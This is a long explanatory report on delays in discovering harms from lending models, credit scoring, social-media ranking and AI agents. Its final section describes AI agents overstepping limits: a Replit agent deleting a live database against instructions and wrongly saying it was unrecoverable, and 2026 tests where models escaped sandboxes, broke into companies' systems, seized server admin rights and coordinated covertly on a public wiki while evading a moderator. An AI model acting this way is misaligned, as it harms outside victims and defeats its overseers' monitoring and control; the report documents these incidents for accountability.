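A lender can use a model for a long time before outsiders learn how it treats different groups, as in the case of Earnest Operations, a US student loan company. On 10 July 2025, Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts US$2.5 million in a settlement. The state alleges that the company failed to test its models for unequal effects on different groups and trained them on arbitrary human decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

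One of the disputed inputs was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different results because they had attended different colleges. The state alleged that this input made Earnest's model more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, in approvals and loan terms. An applicant could not have seen such a disparity without knowing how the model treated thousands of other people. The state also alleged that Earnest sent applicants inaccurate explanations of its refusals, so they could not properly understand even their own cases.

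The state also objected to a "knockout rule" that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. An inspector can find a rule like that on the first day by reading the code, without 42 months of data. The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's swapped formulas the same way.

It's hard to say how long these practices went undiscovered. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest had used AI-based underwriting models since 2014, so the delay was at most about 11 years. But the company may have added the college default rate or the knockout rule later, and the attorney general's announcement gives no starting date for either. Investigators must also have recognised the problem some time before the settlement. The case is better evidence that a lender can operate for years without testing its models than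 that discovery takes 11 years.

At the time of the settlement, Regulation B's ordinary 25-month period would have covered applications that Earnest decided from June 2023 onward. The exception for investigations might not have extended that period, because the exception applies to investigations by the US Attorney General and the agencies that enforce the federal Act, which may not include a state attorney general acting under state law. Lenders usually have a separate duty to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

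Much of the Massachusetts case concerned *disparate impact*, in which a rule that is neutral on its face puts one group at a disadvantage. In *disparate treatment*, a lender deliberately treats people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* describes it as the first time in the Act's nearly 50 years that the regulator has said the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

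Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three changes, and record-keeping isn't among them, so the 25-month retention period remains. The law firm says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. States can still apply their own laws, and a gap that a lender can't explain is still useful evidence of deliberate discrimination. But because the CFPB no longer treats an unintended gap as a violation, it has less reason to look for one, and lenders have less reason to test for one. If lenders stop testing, gaps will take longer to discover, but the retention period will be the same.

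### The Equifax coding error

Some errors in credit scoring are discovered much faster. Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, companies that collect people's credit histories and sell reports and scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a server that calculated scores. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), the server then calculated some facts about people's histories using a fixed date instead of the current one. The facts that could be wrong included the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit enquiries in a month, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*. Equifax fed the wrong figures into the scoring formulas and sold the resulting scores.

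A borrower might have seen that her score was 655, but she had no way of knowing that it should have been 680. The information in her credit report was correct, so checking the report for mistakes would not have helped.

Russell's *Credit Rating Agency Pays $725K Penalty*, citing the New York Attorney General, reports that Equifax discovered the error in March, so it went undetected for two weeks at most. Equifax dates the repair to 6 April, and the CFPB to 8 April.

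Telling people about the error took longer. National Mortgage Professional reported that lenders received the first warnings in May. On 1 June Fannie Mae (2022), which buys home loans from lenders, announced that the error might have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in that period. Fortune (2022) notes that Equifax made a public statement on 2 August, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported the problem. Lenders therefore waited about two months for disclosure, and most borrowers waited about four. Some lenders could correct a loan's price once they knew, but the August statement came too late for borrowers who had already given up on buying a house.

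Estimates of how many people the error affected vary because they measure different things. Equifax (2022) announced that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more. The CFPB's later count, also based on the company's analysis, covered only people whose scores had fallen. More than 600,000 people's scores fell by at least ten points, including 139,000 whose scores fell by at least 25. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the lawyers who sued for consumers said about 4 million people had any difference in a reported score or related figure.

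Equifax could produce these numbers because it still had what it needed to repeat the calculation. In 2022 it compared the scores it had sold with simulated scores from the corrected code. Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax would pay US$100 million without admitting wrongdoing, and that comparison would determine who can claim. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, and the final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. The Dutch inspectors did not make a similar comparison for OxRec, and nobody has identified its victims.

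Equifax could see from the comparison that a score had fallen by 20 points, but only the lender knew whether the drop had led it to refuse the loan or charge a higher interest rate. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that gave borrowers the better terms they should have had, and dozens of lenders and insurers accepted, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Other lenders could lawfully have deleted most of their files on these applicants by the summer of 2024, before the CFPB's order in January 2025 and the class settlement in August 2026.

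Because this information is missing, the settlement gives an equal share to everyone with a valid claim, whether or not the error kept that person from getting a loan. If all 4 million people claimed, each would get US$25 before legal fees and other costs. Fewer people will probably claim, which would make the shares larger. Someone who paid too much for a mortgage will still get the same amount as someone whose lender ignored the difference.

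The same CFPB order describes another Equifax error that took longer to find. In March 2022 a coding mistake duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Staff found 10,000 more duplicates only because they were removing these. Equifax's systems had been creating the additional duplicates since at least January 2020, so they had gone unnoticed for about two years or more.

Deleting records could also cause harm directly. When Equifax removed an item after a consumer's complaint, it normally hid the item but kept a trace of it, so that its systems could recognise the item if a lender or debt collector submitted it again. Sometimes it erased the item completely, and nothing then stopped the same wrong debt from returning to the person's file. Details of earlier disputes were also spread over several systems, and staff had to piece them together. The CFPB ordered Equifax to keep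 a single record of each dispute for three years and telephone recordings for one year. Three years is longer than the two years a consumer has to sue after discovering a violation, but shorter than the five-year outer limit for suing.

### How records cleared the Apple Card

A lender that has done nothing wrong also benefits from good records. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card, in August 2019, and Goldman decided who got one and on what terms. On 7 November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders then described a similar experience. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

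Two couples are not enough to establish discrimination, however large the difference between the spouses' credit limits. The New York State Department of Financial Services therefore obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department's analysts used regression, which compares people while holding other factors constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department concluded that the bank had not broken the law.

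At that volume, sample size hardly limits detection. The hypothetical lender needed 42 months to collect 8,460 applications from men and women, whereas the Apple Card attracted that many New Yorkers in about two days. If approval rates were around 60%, a comparison of 400,000 people could detect a gap of about half a percentage point. Unfair rules can stay hidden for years at small lenders, although each lender harms fewer people in that time.

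The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained of discrimination. In every case the bank could identify the factors behind the decision, such as a missed payment, a high level of debt or a low income. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage. If the bank had kept only the approvals and credit limits, it could not have explained its decision to a woman who suspected that the real reason was her sex.

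The regulator received these explanations, but customers did not. A customer service agent had been unable to explain the original couple's limits. The law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit, so someone approved with an unfairly low limit would not have received a letter explaining it. The regulator criticised the bank for not explaining the limits to customers, and the bank and Apple later published more information about how applications were assessed.

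The report gives no estimate of the difference between men and women and no margin of error, and it does not explain how the analysts determined which applicants were women. Because the analysts held credit history constant, they tested only whether the bank treated people with similar histories alike. If past discrimination had left women with shorter or weaker histories, this method would not count the effect against the bank, and the regulator acknowledges in the report that credit scores can carry such disadvantages forward. Still, the data were enough to address the accusation people had actually made. The oldest applications were about 19 months old when the regulator published its report in March 2021, so even the ordinary 25-month retention period would have been long enough.

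### Files that leave out race and sex

The invented lender knew which of its applicants were women, a large advantage over most real lenders. Regulation B generally forbids US lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex, so that the people and models making the decisions don't have this information. But the rule also keeps the information from anyone who wants to check those decisions. A lender could keep every application for ten years and still be unable to tell whether it treated Black and white applicants differently.

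The main exception is for loans to buy or refinance the borrower's own home, where lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex and keep the answers with the application. Under certain conditions, lenders may also ask when they test themselves for discrimination, and they must keep the results for 25 months. In 2010 Congress told lenders to collect similar information about the owners of small businesses, but the CFPB's latest revision of the rules gives them until 1 January 2028 to comply. The home-loan and small-business rules don't cover credit cards or student loans for individuals, the products in the Apple Card and Earnest cases.

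Investigators therefore often have to guess applicants' sex and race. They can infer sex from a first name, with some mistakes. For race, the usual American method starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe themselves, then adjusts them for the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. This gives a probability for each person, which may be useful for comparing large groups but is a poor basis for deciding who should get compensation.

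Wrong guesses can also make a gap look smaller. Suppose the invented lender guesses applicants' sex from their first names and puts 10% of men in the women's group and 10% of women in the men's. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the approval rates of 60% and 57% will appear as 59.7% and 57.3%. The apparent gap is then 2.4 points instead of three, and the lender needs about 6,610 applicants in each group to detect it. Collecting that many takes 66 months, six months longer than the first applicants have to sue. In practice the mistakes may not be random, and the estimated gap could then be too large or too small.

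Estimating applicants' race and sex requires their names and addresses, which a lender would normally remove first when anonymising old files. A lender that removes them after 25 months may still have every income, score and outcome, but it can no longer sort the applicants by race or sex. It could make the estimates beforehand and store them away from the staff and models that make lending decisions. It would then hold guesses, some of them wrong, about the race of people who never agreed to that.

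## Gradual effects of recommender systems on their users

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user and in what order, usually by predicting what they will watch, like or comment on. Unlike a rejected loan applicant, who knows that a lender made a decision about them, people on social media rarely notice these decisions because the system makes hundreds a day.

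Suppose Instagram shows a 14-year-old girl 30 videos of slim women exercising every day for two years, and she develops an eating disorder. Each video follows the app's rules and might do her good on its own, and nobody can identify one that caused the disorder. She might have become ill anyway. She may also have seen so many of these videos because she was already worried about her weight and lingered on them. Her history alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, so researchers have to compare many people whose feeds differed. The average effect may be small, and detecting a small effect requires a large sample.

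### The records a comparison needs

| Record | What a researcher learns from it | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed each person | Who saw the material, and how much of it | It is bulky and personal, so platforms have good reason to delete it early or keep only totals |
| The ranking version | Which rules chose the posts on a given day | Platforms change the rules often and rarely publish the changes |
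| The experiment group | Whether chance decided who got which feed | The list is short, but it means little without the other records |
| The outcome | How people felt or behaved afterwards | Doctors, schools and survey firms usually hold it, not the platform |

Platforms probably keep records of what each person saw for less time than other records. If three billion users each saw 100 posts a day, the platform would add 300 billion entries daily. Platforms publish little about how long they keep them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, states in its privacy policy that it decides case by case how long it needs information. Google announced in June 2020 that YouTube would by default delete the viewing history of new accounts after 36 months. That history lists the videos a person watched but not the suggested videos they scrolled past.

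Meta combined exposure and outcome records in an internal study of teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Reuters made the study public in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). According to Duan Zhiheng's summary of that report for the Taiwanese site cnyes, the researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how Instagram made them feel about their bodies, then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of those posts focused on body shape or disordered eating, compared with 3.3% among the others.

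The researchers stressed that this did not prove that Instagram made anyone feel worse, and some of the teenagers may have sought out such posts. The study had no experimental group. If Meta had shown fewer of these posts to a randomly chosen half of the teenagers and then asked all of them the same question, it could have concluded that the feed caused a difference between the two groups' answers.

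### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts each user sees, would favour interaction with friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the points the company used to measure success. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment 30, even if the comment was angry. The company then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other.

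Facebook's staff saw signs of trouble within months. In surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, told a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain because it had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists similarly concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was making angry posts more prominent.

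In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party blamed the change in how Facebook ranked posts for making its own posts more negative. The party estimated that 80% of its posts were now negative, up from half. That month, a data scientist proposed limiting the reach of posts that had spread beyond the original poster's friends and followers. Facebook reduced part of the weighting for civic and health information in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it substantially reduced user interaction.

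*The Wall Street Journal* published these warnings in September 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Staff had recognised the problem by April 2019, so the discovery delay was at most 15 months and the disclosure delay at least 29 months. Publishers and political parties had seen some of the effects, but they didn't know that Facebook's own researchers agreed with them.

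Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The memos don't disprove this. They are good evidence of what the staff believed and when, but they don't show how much angrier any user's feed became or how that affected the user. To measure that in September 2021, an outsider would have needed to know what users had seen nearly four years earlier, in late 2017, before the change.

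### A ranking fault that entered the code in 2019

Facebook ranks some posts lower in the feed, such as those that outside fact-checkers have marked as doubtful. In October 2021 its engineers noticed that some of these posts were spreading widely instead. Unable to find the cause, they watched the surge subside after a few weeks and then flare up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022, according to The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022).

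Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) reports that the bug in Facebook's News Feed dated from 2019. Gizmodo's *Facebook's News Feed Boosted Bad Posts for Six Months* adds that it began causing problems in late 2021. If so, the bug existed for about two years before it harmed anyone, and the discovery delay was roughly five months, from the first surge until the engineers understood the cause. Staff noticed the effect in October 2021, but a smaller effect could have gone unnoticed before then, in which case the delay was more than two years.

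The public found out on 31 March 2022, less than three weeks after the repair, when the news site The Verge published an article about a leaked internal report (Carpenter, 2022, *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*).

Reports differ on how much damage the failure did. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) cites the internal report's estimate that the failure exposed as many as half of all News Feed views to potential risks. Gizmodo reported this as half of all users, not half of all views. Protocol reported that views of posts Facebook should have demoted rose by up to 30%. Meta said that the fault affected only a very small number of views, because most posts are never eligible for demotion, and that it had no lasting effect on the company's measurements.

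These statements can all be true. If posts due for demotion normally made up 2% of views, a 30% increase would bring them to 2.6%. That is a small change in one person's feed but a very large number of extra views across Facebook. Six months of logs would have shown that winter's surges, but the engineers also needed more than two years of code history to trace the fault to 2019.

### The 2020 election experiments

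Researchers can avoid many of the problems of old records by setting up a comparison in advance. Meta let outside academics do this before the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first and left others with the usual algorithm. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, the sample was about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented.

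Users with the chronological feed saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but over three months their political attitudes and knowledge did not differ significantly from those of users with the algorithmic feed. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than without it. Some readers took this to mean that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

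The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and the algorithm changed partway through. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures, some meant to make unreliable news less visible. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a separate Meta dataset of views of shared links, and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021.

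The lower share applied to 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those days, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 32% less of it than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less. This estimate is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that election misinformation may have surged at the time, in which case the measures cut untrustworthy content by more than 24%.

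Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and said the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. The finding on attitudes is less vulnerable to the criticism than the finding on misinformation, but both rest on a comparison with an unusually cautious algorithm.

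Accounts of what the academics knew differ slightly. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

The researchers registered their plan before they began, so nobody could suspect them of changing it to suit the results. Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures are still not public, so nobody outside the company can properly work out which part of the result came from which version. A dated list of versions, describing what each one changed, is therefore as much a part of the evidence as the data on users, and it would be far smaller.

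Running the experiment again can't settle the matter either. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that it took place before Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021. Even a working copy of the 2020 software would only partly help. Equifax could recalculate an old credit score because the borrower's history had stayed the same. But if people had seen different posts in 2020, they would have clicked on different things, and the system would have learned different habits from them.

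### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have run feed experiments without a platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published one in *Science* in November 2025. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension that could re-order their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts. For ten days, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others, and left the comparison groups' feeds unchanged.

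Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Reducing the hostile posts made these feelings about two points warmer, and increasing them made the feelings about two points colder. The researchers had written the re-ranking software themselves, so they knew which version each participant had and could record what it did. They still depended on X for the posts, and a ten-day experiment is too short to show whether the change lasts.

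Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a longer experiment in *Nature* in February 2026. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it did not move back.

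The researchers attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow more conservative activists, and users kept following them after it was switched off. If so, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss its earlier effects. That might help explain why the 2020 experiments found no change in attitudes, although the platforms, years and users were different. A record of someone's feed during an experiment may also not be enough, because what they see partly depends on whom an older version of the algorithm led them to follow.

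### Harm to teenagers and the 2026 trials

US courts have begun to hear claims about much longer exposure. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, so the relevant history went back about 14 years. Associated Press' *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reports that the jury set damages at US$6 million, half of them punitive, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed that the companies were liable.

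Kaley's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her illness, not that social media was its main cause. She said she did not have the negative feelings behind her diagnosis of body dysmorphia, a distorted view of one's own appearance, before she used social media and its photo filters. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Her lawyers responded with medical records describing problems with social media.

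YouTube, citing its own data, told the jury that Kaley had watched Shorts, its feed of short videos, for an average of about one minute a day since the feature began. But YouTube launched Shorts in 2020, when she was about 14, so the figure leaves out eight years of earlier use, as well as all ordinary videos. A platform that holds the viewing records can choose which summary to present, and users usually have no comparable records.

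American law shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content Kaley saw and consider only the design, such as feeds that never end. A full list of the posts she saw would therefore have been less useful to the jury than to a scientist. In a separate case in New Mexico, state investigators made their own records by posing as children online and documenting the sexual messages they received. A jury there also found against Meta in March.

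Internal documents were important evidence of what the companies knew. The earliest to become public came from the Haugen papers. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) used them to report on the company's research into teenage girls. Facebook released some of the slides with its own notes. In one note, it pointed out that the results rest on participants' perceptions and that the method was "not fit" to evaluate causal claims.

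Court filings in a related case brought by US school districts describe a stronger kind of study, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen tested in 2020 what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week (Carrier Management, 2025). Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filings allege that Meta then abandoned the research and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The public learned of the study five years later, in November 2025.

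People in the study knew they had left Facebook and may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The study also tested Facebook as a whole, so it can't show whether the ranking was to blame. Its inconclusive result is a reason to run a better study, but during the five-year gap outside researchers couldn't use Meta's findings to do so.

No appeal court has yet settled the legal questions. The trial judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict in June 2026, and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. In August Meta agreed to pay up to US$18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers, ended in settlements, the last with Snap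 on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, so the payments are weak evidence about causation.

Scientists disagree about whether social media harms young people. *Social Media Is Harming Young People* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) argues that the harms to individual users are so varied and widespread that they amount to harm across the population. It also concludes that social media contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent mental illness in many Western countries during the 2010s. This second claim is harder to establish because it requires ruling out other changes in those years as explanations for the rise.

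Sceptics reply that much of the evidence is correlational. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026) argues that smartphones may do harm mainly by displacing sleep, time with friends and sustained attention. The choice of studies also seems to matter. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

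One of the largest experiments, reported by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in 2025, compared adults who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election with adults who left for only one week. The six-week group's emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations relative to the one-week group. This is a small effect, enough to move someone in the middle of a line of 100 people ordered by mood up about two places.

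Six weeks away from Facebook as an adult is very different from growing up with Instagram. A teenager who quits alone may also feel left out because her friends are still there, but the effect might be quite different if they all quit together. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit separate individuals better than systems in which people affect each other. The existing evidence supports the view that some teenagers are harmed, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many, or of how much the ranking contributes.

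### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Few outsiders can do this research unless platforms share their data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on minors, elections or public health. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks her independence, funding and plans for protecting the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request.

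The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of data researchers may request match the table above quite well. They include what individual users saw, how the platform personalised its recommendations, and the results of tests on new features. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that anyone can see on the platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to that public data.

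Article 40 requires platforms to share data, but not to keep it. A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request if it lacks access to the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Suppose a platform deletes its records of what users saw once they are six months old. A researcher who asks in December 2026 about a 2024 ranking change would get none of those records from that time, and the platform would have complied with Article 40. She could still ask for any test results and version history it had kept.

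Under two other parts of the Act, platforms must assess their own systemic risks at least once a year and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Those documents may describe the ranking system and summarise tests, but they need not include a record of what each user saw.

The Commission can also order a platform to preserve documents when checking its compliance. In January 2025 it told X to keep internal documents about future changes to its recommender algorithms until the end of that year, and it later extended the order to the end of 2026. These documents are close to the dated list of versions that the Facebook study lacked. But like a legal hold, the order covers only the platform under suspicion, and it can't recover anything X deleted before it was issued.

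## Single damaging acts by AI agents

An AI agent can do serious damage with a single command, whereas a recommender system may take years to harm anyone. Pustozerova and colleagues use an EU definition under which agents act with limited human involvement and pursue goals instead of isolated tasks. For example, an agent asked to build a customer database may take hundreds of steps, in which it runs programs and reads, changes and deletes files. How soon anyone notices a harmful step depends largely on whether somebody is monitoring whatever it damages.

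In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin knew within about a day and told the public himself. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. The agent's mistake shows why an investigator needs the log as well as the agent's account.

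Lemkin found out quickly because he was using the data and knew which program could have deleted it. The same is probably true of the developers in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), who reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had deleted their work. But an agent that copies a database leaves the original in place, so the owner may see nothing wrong.

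### The testing incidents of 2026

Before AI companies release a model, they test how well it can hack. They turn off some of its usual safeguards, give it a practice target and normally try to keep it off the internet. In 2026 several models got onto the internet anyway and broke into real organisations' systems. Separately, OpenAI agents working on a web-research task filled a volunteer-run wiki with messages to one another.

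| What happened | First harmful act | When the developer found out | Discovery delay | When the public found out | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | More than six months | 9 September | Less than six weeks |
| Three other Claude models broke into three organisations | April | 24 July | About three months | 30 July | Six days |
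| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems | May | Late July | About two months | 18 September | About seven weeks |
| OpenAI agents filled a German-language wiki with messages | 24 May | Apparently 21 June | About four weeks | 4 September | About 11 weeks |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Nine days | 21 July | One day |

Meta has disclosed a similar break-in. The UK AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

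### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, had the shortest delay in the table and is the only victim known to have detected a break-in itself. OpenAI's agents had inferred that it might hold the answers to their test, and they broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July to look for them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion that week, so detection took five days at most. The company's software uses a language model to separate worrying signals from routine activity, and several signals together revealed the intruder. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed what had happened in hours, when it would normally have taken days. They could tell that the intruder was a group of AI agents, but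 not which model the agents were using or who was running them.

Like Hugging Face, OpenAI did not know at first that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its security staff to unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

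Hugging Face's log showed what the intruder had done but not who it was, and OpenAI had the agents' records but had not yet connected them with the break-in. The two companies found the cause by comparing their records. If either had deleted its records within a week, they might not have made the link. In most of the other cases, the victim did not know it should be keeping records.

OpenAI had also received warnings. On about 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought the server down, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the server and resumed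 testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It reports that the leaders in charge of incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The nine-day delay in the table therefore covers only the break-in at Hugging Face. Parts of the company had known for weeks that agents were getting out, much as some officials at the Dutch benefits office had known that parents were being wronged.

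When the staff took the old server offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage. OpenAI's later timeline goes back to a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April, 11 weeks earlier.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on DSE wiki, a 25-year-old site for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade, and used it to share answers to timed research questions. The incident has at least three possible discovery dates, depending on who had to recognise what for it to count as discovered.

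*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that a volunteer moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. The moderator recognised the harm, a flood of junk on the site, but not its cause. Later that month the agents detected that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ".

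collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, an investigation by four outside researchers, finds that internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped posting almost completely the next day. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found out and stepped in. The company said nothing publicly about the wiki until they published their findings on 4 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, describes the activity as undetected until late August, which is right for outsiders but probably about two months too late for OpenAI.

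Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation for its silence. OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases. It promised to work on one. The damage to the nearly dormant wiki was small, but the moderator spent part of June cleaning up after the agents, when someone could have told their owner to stop them.

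Wikis keep a history of edits, so the researchers could reconstruct about 18,000 posts, including many that the moderator had deleted. A few deleted pages are permanently lost because DSE wiki saved only edits longer than 64 characters, and another site the agents used saved only those longer than 100. The researchers also lacked the agents' written reasoning, which only OpenAI has. They could show what the agents told one another, but could not determine whether the task was part of training or a test.

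### How one discovery led to the next

Anthropic and Google found their break-ins only after someone else's discovery gave them a reason to look. OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later. On 27 July, Anthropic informed Irregular, an outside firm that had run its tests.

Irregular had also run the tests in which Gemini entered three companies' systems. Irregular said it notified the relevant AI companies in late July, according to *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google said it had contacted the affected companies, but the article doesn't give a date.

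The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. One of the attacks did leave visible evidence, because Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. PyPI's automatic defences removed the software in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. PyPI treated it like any other malicious upload, and nobody traced it to an Anthropic test until July.

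US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. He also asked whether anyone had kept the network logs of the tests, and whose job it was to read them. His criticism seems fair for the systems Anthropic had before July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automatic checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

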